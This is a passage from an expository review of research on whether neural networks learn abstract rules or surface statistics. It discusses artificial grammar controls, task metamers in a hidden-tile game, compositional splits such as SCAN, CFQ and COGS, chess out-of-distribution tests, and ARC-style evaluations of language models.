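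Redington and Chater also criticise the habit of comparing people's scores with chance. In two of the five studies they found with an untrained group, that group scored 56% or 57%, reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. The untrained people may have noticed during the test which strings looked unusual. In the standard materials, all the grammatical strings begin with V or M, but 8 of the 25 ungrammatical ones begin with another letter. Redington and Chater therefore recommend including an untrained group. They also recommend training two groups on different grammars and giving both the same test, so that each group's ungrammatical strings are the other group's grammatical ones.

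Controlling for fragments did not remove all evidence of rules. Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition*, found that people's judgements depended separately on whether a string followed the rules and on how familiar its fragments were. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* describes credible evidence on both sides and notes that grammars of this type are a poor way to decide the question, because the permitted fragments capture most of their structure. *Chunking or not chunking* reports that most of the more recent studies favour fragments.

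Researchers can also adjust for fragments after the test. *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* counted how often the pairs and triples in each test item had occurred in training, with special symbols for the beginning and end. It then used regression to estimate whether people also responded to relations between words further apart. Like matching, this works only for the fragments that someone has thought to count.

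### A game with hidden tiles

Kumar and colleagues applied a matched control to meta-learning, or training on many related tasks. In the game they used, a player sees a 7 by 7 grid of white tiles with one red tile showing. Clicking a white tile reveals it as red or blue. The game ends when the player has found all the red tiles, and the aim is to reveal as few blue ones as possible. Each board is a separate task, with a new arrangement of red tiles to discover.

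In the first study (2020), Kumar and colleagues generated the boards with a grammar that makes chains, trees and loops. Each shape grows from the single red tile showing when the game begins. A chain grows in a straight line, adding one tile at each end. A tree adds pairs of tiles at right angles to each other and never fills a 2 by 2 block. A loop begins with a 2 by 2 block and adds more. After each step, the grammar stops with probability one half, and it also stops if the next step would go off the board.

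Knowing the grammar helps a great deal. If a player knows that the shape is a chain, and that horizontal and vertical chains are equally common, the first click next to the starting tile has a 50% chance of hitting a blue tile, but it reveals the direction either way. The player need not make another mistake, because the chain grows equally at both ends and the game stops at the last red tile. Such a player clicks an average of 0.5 blue tiles per board, however long the chain is. A player who knows only that red tiles tend to be next to each other will keep trying tiles on either side of the line.

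### How the control boards are made

To make control boards, Kumar and colleagues first trained a small network to fill in missing tiles. They hid one random tile on a board from the grammar and trained the network to reproduce the whole board. The network learned to estimate the probability that a tile is red given the colours of the other 48. They trained it on every board the grammar can produce, and it reached about 99% accuracy.

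They then used the network to make new boards by a method called Gibbs sampling. Each board starts with every tile coloured red or blue at random. The procedure hides one tile, uses the network to estimate the probability that this tile is red, and colours it red with that probability and blue otherwise. It repeats this for the other tiles in random order, always using the current colours of the rest. One pass through all 49 tiles is a sweep, and each board takes 20 sweeps, or 980 decisions. The random starting pattern gradually gives way to one that is likely according to the network.

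Suppose a network has learned to fill in a missing letter of a six-letter palindrome by copying the letter in the matching position. If it always copies correctly, a single sweep of this procedure turns any random string into a palindrome, so the supposed control strings all follow the rule. If it copies correctly 95% of the time, each pair of letters matches with probability 0.95 at the end of a sweep. All three pairs then match with probability $0.95^3$, or about 86%, and the other 14% of strings break the rule. Forty-letter strings have twenty pairs, so about 64% of them break it.

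The control task therefore contains the patterns the network learned but not the ones it missed. Kumar and colleagues write that the probability of each tile given all the others contains all the relevant statistical information about the boards, so the control boards differ from the originals only because the network is imperfect. If it had learned those probabilities perfectly and applied them correctly even to the random starting boards, its boards would have followed the grammar too.

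Kumar and colleagues first called such a control a null task distribution. In the second study they called it a task metamer, meaning a control task that matches a rule-generated task on chosen statistics but was not generated by the rule. The term comes from the study of vision, where metamers are colours that look identical but consist of different mixtures of wavelengths.

To check the match, they compared three numbers:

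- the number of red tiles minus the number of blue ones
- the number of neighbouring pairs with the same colour minus the number with different colours
- the number of triples (a tile, its neighbour, and that neighbour's neighbour) with the same colour minus the number of the rest

None of the three differed significantly between the two kinds of board in the first study.

### People and agents on the two kinds of board

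Kumar and colleagues recruited 50 people online and gave half of them 24 rule-made boards and the other half 24 control boards, with no practice beforehand. They also trained separate agents on each kind of board, using reinforcement learning over a million games, and tested them on the same boards as the people. The agents were recurrent networks, which carry information from one move to the next, and they chose which tile to click.

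People revealed fewer blue tiles on the rule-made boards than on the control boards, while the agents revealed more. This is hard to explain if the agents had learned the grammar, which should have helped them as it helped people.

The way people played also suggests that they were working out the shape. On rule-made boards, they found red tiles at a higher rate in the second half of a game than in the first, as expected if they first identified the shape and then completed it. The agents' rate fell during these games but rose on control boards. In one example, once people had seen enough tiles to recognise a chain, they clicked only along its line, while the agents kept revealing blue tiles beside it.

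The grammar could have produced some of the control boards, and people did better on these than on the other control boards. The agents did not find them easier, as they should have if the boards were easier for some unrelated reason, such as a tidier shape. Because this comparison involves the same people playing a single set of boards, it cannot reflect a difference between the two groups.

The original agent was a weak player. People beat it on both kinds of board, and it did worse than a simple program that picks a red tile at random and clicks one of its unrevealed neighbours. Its failure to learn the grammar is therefore weak evidence that a network can score well without learning the rule. The agent may have played badly partly because its design made it hard to learn that neighbouring tiles tend to match.

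Kumar and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the agent's first layer with a convolutional one, which processes every small patch of neighbouring tiles in the same way. The new agent had fewer parameters but played much better. It beat the simple program and also beat people on the control boards, but people still beat it on the rule-made ones. This crossed result, which psychologists call a double dissociation, rules out the explanation that the agent was simply a worse player than people.

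### Eight rules and four designs of network

In the second study (2023), Kumar and colleagues replaced the grammar with eight separate rules, some inspired by patterns that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had chosen to be difficult for simple networks. They made metamers for each rule with a separate filling-in network. Fifty people played each of the 16 resulting kinds of board, 800 in all. The agents trained on two million games, and their design included a convolutional layer from the start.

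Boards with more red tiles can produce more mistakes, so the researchers adjusted every score for the difficulty of the board. They ran the program that clicks random neighbours of red tiles 1,000 times on each board. If the program revealed an average of $\mu$ blue tiles with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a player who revealed $b$ of them scored

$$z = \frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Lower scores are better. A score of −2 means that the player revealed fewer blue tiles than the program's average by two standard deviations.

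These results are for all eight rules together. Here $t$ is the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty, and $p$ is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference.

| Comparison | Better result | Size of t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on rule-made boards and metamers | Rule-made boards | 13.8 | below 0.001 |
| Agents on rule-made boards and metamers | Metamers | 4.9 | below 0.001 |
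| People and agents on rule-made boards | People | 13.2 | below 0.001 |
| People and agents on metamers | Agents, slightly | 0.95 | 0.341 |

In their introduction, Kumar and colleagues write that networks did significantly better than people on metamers. The comparison pooled across all eight rules does not support this, because a lead as large as the networks' would appear by chance about a third of the time. But the networks were significantly ahead on the metamers of seven rules and far behind on those of the eighth, the cross.

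The supplement to the preprint by Kumar and colleagues gives the results for each rule. For five rules (copy, rectangle, connected, pyramid and zigzag), people did significantly better than agents on the rule-made boards, while agents did significantly better than people on the metamers. The double dissociation therefore holds for most of the rules, although not for the pooled scores. The preprint's text reports a significant lead for people on seven kinds of rule-made board, but the supplement shows one for only those five. Agents did significantly better on rule-made trees, and the difference was not significant for symmetry or the cross.

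Kumar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three other designs. An Episodic Planning Network adds a store of recent moves to the recurrent network. A transformer processes the 49 tiles as a sequence. CoRelNet receives only the similarity between each pair of tiles. All three did significantly better on metamers across the eight rules combined, but the results for individual rules varied. The table shows which kind of board each network did better on, with a dash where the difference was not significant.

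| Rule | People | Recurrent agent | Episodic Planning Network | Transformer | CoRelNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy (a 3 by 3 pattern appears twice) | Rule-made | Metamer | Metamer | Metamer | Metamer |
| Symmetry (mirrored across a row or column) | – | Metamer | Metamer | Metamer | Rule-made |
| Rectangle | Rule-made | Rule-made | Metamer | Metamer | Metamer |
| Connected (one closed loop) | Rule-made | Metamer | Rule-made | Rule-made | Rule-made |
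| Tree (branches without a 2 by 2 block) | Rule-made | – | Metamer | Rule-made | Metamer |
| Pyramid | Rule-made | Metamer | Rule-made | Metamer | Metamer |
| Cross (two lines that intersect) | Rule-made | Rule-made | Metamer | Metamer | Metamer |
| Zigzag | Rule-made | – | Metamer | Metamer | Metamer |

Copy is the only rule on which all four designs did better with metamers. It requires comparing tiles that may be far apart, so it is not surprising that networks had difficulty with it. For every other rule, at least one design either did better on the rule-made boards or showed no significant difference. Networks generally did better with metamers in these experiments, but a researcher could not have used that tendency to predict how a particular network would do on a particular rule.

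### What better scores on control boards can mean

An agent that has learned the rule can still do better on metamers than on rule-made boards. Each comparison is between two sets of agents, one trained on each kind of board, so it partly measures which kind is easier to learn. The rule-made boards might also leave more to chance at the beginning of a game, when even a player who knows the rule has to guess. The adjusted scores correct for how hard a board is for a program that clicks random neighbours, which may differ from how hard it is for a player who knows the rule. Comparing the agents with the best possible play on each kind of board would be more informative.

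Kumar and colleagues also took agents trained only on rule-made boards and tested them on metamers, for the rules where agents and people differed most. For some rules, these agents did at least as well on the metamers as on new boards from the rule they had trained on. An agent that had learned the rule and relied on it should have done worse on boards that break it. The metamers might be easier to play, but these agents had no opportunity to adapt to them.

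The researchers also looked at single moves in partly finished games. On one board, the agent tended to click a tile that had to be blue for the board to be symmetrical. Most people clicked a tile that had to be red, and the rest chose tiles that could still have been red. On a pyramid board, the agent clicked below the base, while most people filled in the base. These mistakes are more direct evidence than the average scores, because the rule determines the right answer and the agent gets it wrong. But the researchers showed only a few boards, from rules on which the agents had done especially badly, and only ten people played each one. Counting such mistakes across all the test boards would show how often the agents broke the rules.

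### Whether the statistics really match

The three statistics that Kumar and colleagues checked describe only small groups of neighbouring tiles, so two boards can have the same values for all three even if only one follows the rule. For example, a board follows the copy rule if it has an L-shape of three red tiles near the centre, an identical L in a corner, and blue tiles everywhere else. If the central L is turned by 90 degrees, the two shapes are no longer copies, but the numbers of red tiles, matching neighbours and matching triples stay the same, as long as the L is far enough from the edge and from the other shape.

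The filling-in network receives the whole board, so it could have learned relations between distant tiles, but these checks cannot measure how well it learned them. If the metamers lack some complicated statistic of the rule-made boards, the agents may have done worse on the rule-made boards because that statistic was hard to learn. The agents would still have failed to benefit from the rule, but we could not conclude that they had learned all the statistics and missed only the rule.

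A non-significant difference also doesn't show that two sets of boards match, because a comparison of a few boards could easily miss a real difference. Since a computer can generate as many boards as a researcher wants, it would be better to measure each difference precisely and decide in advance how small it must be to count as a match. In the second study, even the usual test found significant differences in the pair and triple statistics for the pyramid and symmetry boards.

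A control cannot match the original task on every statistic, because the probability of each complete board is itself a statistic, and two sources that agree on all of those probabilities are the same source. A researcher must therefore decide which statistics count as surface statistics and which belong to the rule. Perruchet and Pacteau did this explicitly when they chose letter pairs. In the tile studies, the limits of the filling-in network largely determined which statistics counted as surface statistics.

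### Boards made by a network for networks

A metamer preserves what one neural network learned about a rule, and another network may learn the same patterns easily. The agents could then do well on metamers because a network had already removed the patterns that are hard for networks to learn. In the published version of the second study, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the metamers may contain statistics that artificial agents learn more easily than people do.

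Each of the four designs did significantly better on rule-made boards than on metamers for at least two rules. If metamers were easier for neural networks in general, every design should have done better on them for every rule, so ease of learning cannot be the whole explanation. But the filling-in network could still have made metamers easier for the agents on average, and the study's main result is an average.

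Researchers could test this by making the controls differently. They could ask people to draw boards that look like the rule-made ones, or change a few tiles on each rule-made board so that it breaks the rule but keeps the same counts. Vompa and Tammet similarly altered each of their logic puzzles to reverse its answer, but some clues remained. If agents did better on several kinds of control, each with different faults, the faults would be less likely to explain the result.

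### People's head start

People had seen lines, rectangles and symmetrical objects all their lives before they played the game. The researchers gave them no training because they assumed people already had the relevant abilities. People may therefore have scored better on rule-made boards because they recognised familiar shapes, rather than because they inferred a rule from the examples. Kumar and colleagues give the concept of a rectangle as an example of prior knowledge that could have helped.

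There is some evidence that people learned during the first study, because they improved over the 24 boards, and more on rule-made boards than on control boards. But someone who gradually notices that all the shapes are chains, trees or loops may only be working out which familiar ideas apply. The agents, by contrast, had to learn from scratch that neighbouring tiles are related, that shapes have edges, and that a line usually continues.

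Research on artificial grammars has the opposite imbalance. People usually see a few dozen examples, while the neural networks they are compared with have trained on large datasets, sometimes with considerable overlap between the training and test strings. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* concludes that this makes substantial comparisons with human learning difficult. In the tile studies, the agents had far more practice at the game than people did but no other experience, so the difference between them could come from their experience, their design, or both.

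This matters less for deciding whether an agent learned the rule, because the agent's move on the symmetrical board is wrong regardless of how people play. People's results are useful mainly because they show that the rule-made boards contain something a player can use, and that the metamers lack at least part of it.

The agents were also small networks that had trained only on this game. The transformers had at most nine layers. The results do not show whether a network that had already learned about shapes from pictures or text would make the same mistakes.

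In a 2022 follow-up, Kumar and another group of colleagues tried to give agents some of the abstractions that people use. While learning a similar grid task, the agents also learned to predict representations of people's written descriptions of the boards, or of short computer programs that could draw them. These agents behaved more like people than agents trained with less abstract descriptions or programs. They did not discover the abstractions from the boards alone, since the descriptions came from people and the programs came from a system designed to find reusable parts. But the result suggests that the earlier agents' reliance on statistics depended at least partly on what their training rewarded.

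## Tests on new combinations of familiar parts

Researchers can also test whether a network has learned a rule without building a control task. In a compositional split, they train the network on every part but leave out some combinations of parts, then test it on those combinations. If the network has learned how the parts combine, it should do about as well on these examples as on any others. It should do worse if it relies on which parts usually occur together.

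### SCAN and the missing "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that a network must translate into sequences of actions. There are only 13 words and six actions. Take the command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice":

1. "Jump around left" means turning left and then jumping, four times over, which makes 8 actions.
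2. "Twice" repeats those 8 actions, making 16.
3. "Walk opposite right" means turning right two times and then walking, which makes 3 actions.
4. "Thrice" turns those 3 actions into 9.
5. "And" puts the 9 actions after the 16, for a total of 25.

A word like "twice" has the same effect on whatever it modifies, so anyone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out what "jump twice" means.

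Lake and Baroni trained 180 recurrent network designs. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best design got 99.8% of the rest right. One network scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands, or about 840. However, commands held out at random are new only in a weak sense. Even with 2% of the commands in training, the pieces on either side of "and" or "after" in the test commands had all appeared in training, about eight times each on average.

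In a harder test, Lake and Baroni trained networks on every command that used the other verbs, but included "jump" only as a command by itself. The networks then had to carry out all the longer commands containing "jump", and the best design got 1.2% of them right. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes such failures to real biases in the training data. In this test, "jump" had never appeared next to another word during training.

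The same test with "turn left" gave a very different result, 90.3% accuracy. The networks had seen "turn left" only by itself, but they had produced the same action in many other commands, such as "walk left". Even so, they did not seem to be using a rule. In a typical run of one network, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

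Lake and Baroni found a similar problem in translation. They trained a network on English and French sentences, including 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with a made-up French equivalent. The network then translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy", such as "he is daxy", correctly. It got all eight right with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that a follow-up to SCAN that rearranged familiar words found considerably more evidence of systematic generalization, but that the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned how the words combine.

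### Measuring how new the combinations are

Withholding "jump" tests one kind of novelty that the researchers chose by hand. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to measure novelty across all the combinations in a dataset. It was applied to SCAN and to CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of 239,357 questions that the network must translate into database queries, such as "Did [Dianna Rhodes]'s spouse produce [Soldier Blue]?" A program builds the questions from 443 rules (SCAN uses 38) and records which rules it used for each question.

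Keysers and colleagues call each rule an atom and each group of rules applied together a compound. For instance, researchers might train a network on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then test it on "Who produced Inception?", which combines familiar atoms into a new compound.

Let $p_k$ be the share of item $k$ in the training data and $q_k$ its share in the test. The divergence between the two sets is

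$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes the measure depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose there are two compounds, and the second makes up 90% of the test set. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the divergence is 0.15 if the second compound makes up 10% of the training data and 0.87 if it never appears there. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the figures would be 0.40 and 0.68.

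A search program then divided the examples to make the compound divergence as large as possible, about 0.7, while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02. The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of network on these splits and on random ones.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, most divergent | SCAN, random | SCAN, most divergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
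| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The test examples in the most divergent splits were also longer on average than the training examples, and the networks often left out part of a query. But across CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also fell as divergence increased for networks designed to combine familiar parts.

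### New words and new structures

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests networks on translating English sentences into logical formulas that state who did what to whom. The 24,155 training examples have deliberate gaps, and the test covers 21 kinds of gap with 1,000 examples each. Some gaps involve a single word. For example, "hedgehog" appears in one training sentence, as the subject, and the test uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog." Other gaps involve a structure. In training, phrases such as "on the plate" describe only objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), while the test includes sentences where they describe subjects, such as "The cake on the table burned."

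The networks scored 96% to 99% on an ordinary held-out test, but averaged only 16% to 35% on new combinations, depending on their design. Scores on the new combinations had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across random seeds. The networks did worse on new sentence structures than on new uses of familiar words. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) describes handling the new word uses as "smart template filling". *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) concludes that many networks can handle new word uses, but that new structures require a system designed to process sentence structure.

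### Small gaps in dense data

A network might pass a compositional split because its training data left out only a little. Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) examined this possibility in *Pointer Value Retrieval*. (This is the Zhang of the random-label experiment, not of SimpleLogic.) In the basic version of their task, the input is a row of 11 digits. The first digit is a pointer to one of the other ten, and the answer is the digit it points to. A pointer of 0 picks out the next digit, and a pointer of 3 picks out the fourth digit after the pointer. If the row begins 3, 7, 1, 4, 6, the answer is 6.

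They also made a picture version with four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit is the pointer, which shows which of the other three corners holds the answer. During training, the researchers kept 1, 2 and 3 out of the top-right corner and other digits out of the other two corners. Two image networks that had scored 100% on an ordinary version of the task did worse than chance when tested only on the missing cases. A pointer of 0 leads to the top-right corner, so no training example with that pointer had 1, 2 or 3 as its answer, and the networks had learned to avoid those answers.

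In a harder version with rows of digits, the pointer picks out a window of $m+1$ neighbouring digits, and the answer is the last digit of their sum. With enough training data, networks went from guessing to perfect scores on held-out examples. One type of network needed about $5 \times 10^{m+3}$ examples to reach a perfect score. Only $10^{m+2}$ combinations of a pointer and a window are possible, so each had appeared about 50 times in training, and the network could have memorised the answers.

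Zhang and colleagues therefore withheld some windows from training. With three-digit windows, for example, they left out every ordering of 0, 1 and 2 and tested only on those. The networks scored 100% once the researchers excluded runs that had learned slowly. Copying the answer from the most similar window would have failed, because changing one digit always changes the last digit of the sum. As in Gray's XOR experiment, the networks must have learned something more general.

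However, the gap covered only 6 of the 1,000 possible windows, whereas in the picture task each corner was missing three or four of the ten digits. Excluding slow runs also makes the result look more reliable than it was. In the study's other experiments, some slow runs fitted all their training examples and still did badly on held-out ones.

### Training on more kinds of example

Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 that networks might learn general rules if they trained in many environments with similar rules and had to generalize to new ones. In 2023, they published a method of this kind called meta-learning for compositionality. An and Du (2026) write in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* that the method showed networks can combine parts as systematically as people when training specifically targets that skill.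 This is strong evidence against the view that neural networks cannot do so, but weaker evidence about networks without such training.

Larger scale may also help, as Redhardt, Akram and Schug argue in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025). But *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) lists that paper among several in which success depends partly on training data that cover the parts and their combinations well enough. In An and Du's experiments with small transformers on SCAN-like commands, adding layers made little difference, but accuracy changed sharply once the training data covered enough combinations.

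A larger vocabulary can have a similar effect. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot practised a third of the possible commands and then attempted the rest. It succeeded on 85.1% of the new commands when the vocabulary had 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but on only 29% with 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns. The larger vocabulary also gave the robot more commands to practise, so the improvement could have come from variety or from more practice.

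Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, separated the variety of the training data from its quantity. They define type diversity as the number of ways the training data build a given type of phrase. "A cat" and "a cat on a mat" are two ways of building a noun phrase. They trained transformers on COGS sentences, added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, and tested the networks on subjects with prepositional phrases, such as "the cake on the table". No subject in the training sentences contained a prepositional phrase. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it.

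| Training sentences | Accuracy on the new structure |
|---|---|
| Original kinds only | 1.7% |
| Phrases such as "eating a bone" in subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases in objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The number of sentences does not explain the increases, because the first row already includes 60% more sentences than the original dataset, which gave 2.1%. Adding verb tenses, which does not add kinds of noun phrase, made little difference. The last increase is less impressive than it looks, because the networks saw the invented phrases as subjects. These phrases have the form "the dog a2 a deck", which is "the dog on a deck" with a nonsense word in place of "on". Moisio and colleagues argue that the networks still had to generalize,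 because the formulas for these phrases used different symbols. Even so, the 73.3% result is better evidence that a network can work out a new structure from less similar ones.

Variety had a large effect in SCAN as well. Moisio and colleagues made 120 versions of the dataset with similar amounts of training data and trained 14 networks on each. Accuracy on the withheld "jump" commands rose from 3% with 10 invented verbs added to 93% with 90, with no other new constructions in the data. The networks also did better on withheld structures when the training data contained more structures of the same type. The researchers conclude that earlier studies found a difference between words and structures because their data had hundreds of nouns but very few kinds of noun phrase. On SLOG, a set of harder structural tests, more variety and changes to the formulas together raised average accuracy from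 27.7% to only 47.7%.

These results also show that higher compound divergence, the CFQ measure of novelty, does not always make a test harder. Adding verbs to the training data increased its divergence from the test, because the training data now contained many combinations that the test did not, but accuracy went up. In the CFQ splits, higher divergence mostly meant that more of the test was unfamiliar.

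### New sequences that do the same thing

A test can contain sequences of steps that never appeared in training but give the same results as sequences that did. Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters. The operations included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, and finding the most frequent letter. Sorting does not affect which letter is most frequent, so sorting before or after finding it gives the same answer. A network trained on one order can therefore answer the other correctly without learning how to combine the operations.

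The researchers grouped sequences of operations that gave the same results and controlled how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Networks trained to give only the final answer were right 4% of the time when no test sequence had an equivalent and 70% of the time when all of them did. With operations that replaced letters according to random tables, no two sequences were equivalent, and accuracy on new sequences was zero. But networks trained to write out the result of each step were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, so the operations were not too hard for a transformer to combine.

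Such overlap is easy to miss. Pruthi and colleagues treated two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same answer for at least 1% of strings. When they raised this threshold to 95%, accuracy on the supposedly unrelated sequences rose from 4% to 84%, because many of those sequences still partly matched ones in training.

The same thing happened when Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, had to predict the output of computer programs. Training on other programs that computed the same functions improved its accuracy substantially, while training on unrelated programs helped only a little. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this. Pruthi and colleagues therefore argue that a test combination should count as new only if it computes something that no training combination computes.

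### Unfamiliar chess boards

Chess has fixed rules, so researchers can test a network on very unusual boards and still know which moves are legal. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions, each labelled with the best move according to Stockfish, a strong chess program. They did not give the network the rules or prevent it from choosing illegal moves. They removed every training position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on the kinds of positions they had removed and on others even less familiar.

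| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with excluded piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Kings, 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had clearly learned more than a set of familiar boards. But it had probably seen most of the possible moves many times in training, because there are only 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways to go from one square to another and the training data contained 525 million positions. Applying those moves to a strange board is still generalization, but less than the strangeness of the board suggests.

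The score also requires only one legal move per position, and a position typically has about 30 legal moves. A harder test is whether the network respects pins, where moving a piece would expose that side's king to attack. Mészáros and colleagues found 342 unfamiliar puzzles with a pinned piece, and the network made an illegal move with that piece in only four. But in many of the others it could have avoided an illegal move by moving a different piece, so we do not know how well it had learned this rule. Positions where the pinned piece would otherwise have the best move would be more informative.

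The network was better at making legal moves than at playing well. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. It came last at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, although about 96% of its moves in that variant were legal.

### When failure does not count against the rule

A network can fail on new combinations even if it has learned how the parts combine. In COGS, two kinds of test sentence have deeper nesting than the training sentences, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced." The formulas the network must produce label each person, thing or event with the position of its word in the sentence, so longer sentences need labels that never appeared in training. Moisio and colleagues point out that this makes the deeper sentences practically impossible for a network, regardless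 of what it has learned about nesting.

The numbering also affected sentences such as "The cake on the table burned." In training, phrases like "on the table" came late in the sentence and so had high numbers. Moisio and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues added filler words such as "um" and changed the word order so that these phrases could also have low numbers. This raised accuracy from 0% to 20.5%, which suggests that the numbering caused some of the original failure, although most of it remained.

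Networks can also fail when a task requires longer outputs than they saw in training. Lake and Baroni trained networks on SCAN commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best network design got 20.8% of the test commands right. When the researchers made the network continue until its answer was the right length, accuracy rose to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong time had caused about half of the errors. But accuracy still fell from 96% for commands with 24 actions to 23% for those with 48.

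A transformer's results on these tests also depend on how it represents position. Some transformers give each input item a fixed code for its place, while others represent how far apart items are. Pruthi and colleagues found that accuracy fell when operations appeared in different places in the test than in training. Among networks that wrote out their steps, those with fixed codes were more sensitive to this change. A network that can apply an operation only in familiar places has not fully learned the rule, but the problem may lie in how it represents position rather than how it combines operations.

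A test may also be unfair because the training data do not determine the right answer. Moisio and colleagues describe a criterion for fairness that Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019. It uses a simple learner that breaks each example into steps and memorises the input and output of every step. A test is fair if the training data give this learner everything it needs to answer by looking up one step after another. In COGS, one step combines a subject with the rest of the sentence. "The hedgehog" and "the baby" have the same logical form, so testing a familiar noun in a new role is fair. "The cake on the table" has a different form, which never appears as a subject in training. The learner has no entry for it, so the test is unfair.

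Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply this criterion. Jabbar and colleagues argued in 2025 that the "cake on the table" test is not well-posed. They observed, among other things, that pretrained language models had no trouble with the structure, having seen it elsewhere. Moisio and colleagues reply that this shows only that the test is hard without such experience. They think that any test meeting the criterion is fair, but that a test can be fair without meeting it, because people easily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered in a subject. Their networks also reached 73.3% on this test without training on prepositional phrases in subjects.

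Goodman showed that any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so no test would be fair if a fair test had to rule out every other answer by logic alone. Even Geiger and colleagues' simple learner has to assume that a step works the same way wherever it occurs. Whether a test is fair therefore depends on what we can reasonably expect a learner to assume.

One check is to add training examples and see how many a network needs. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their networks might have had no reason to treat "jump" as the same sort of word as "walk", so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3% with 8 added examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Lack of evidence had clearly contributed to the original failure, but a learner that already knew what "twice" and "around left" do to any verb should not have needed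 32 examples to learn that "jump" is a verb.

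## Right answers from unintended rules

The networks trained on SCAN and COGS learned from thousands of examples, whereas a large language model can infer a new rule from two or three examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. But its answer often fits several rules. Suppose the prompt shows that [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8], and asks about [5, 6]. In *A2RBench*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that a model might answer [10, 12] because it doubles every number, or because it fits a complicated polynomial to the examples. To find out which rule a model inferred, researchers can ask it to write the rule down.

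### ARC and ConceptARC

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. Chollet based the rules on ideas that he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry.

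In 2024, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on 100 unpublished ARC puzzles at its highest effort setting. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". AI companies now often report ARC scores when they release a model.

ConceptARC, a simpler collection from 2023, covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". It has ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tasks. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues used it to find out which rules language models infer. They tested o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025.

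The model had one attempt at each task and had to return an answer grid and a rule in words. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. In the image version, it was a picture. The researchers compared the models with people from an earlier experiment, who had seen pictures, drawn their answers and described their rules.

Given the tasks as text and a medium limit on reasoning, o3 answered 77.1% correctly, or 75.6% when it could also write and run Python code. People scored 73.0%. Without code, Gemini scored 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. Claude's score rises to 72.5% if right answers in the wrong format are counted.

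### Sorting the rules

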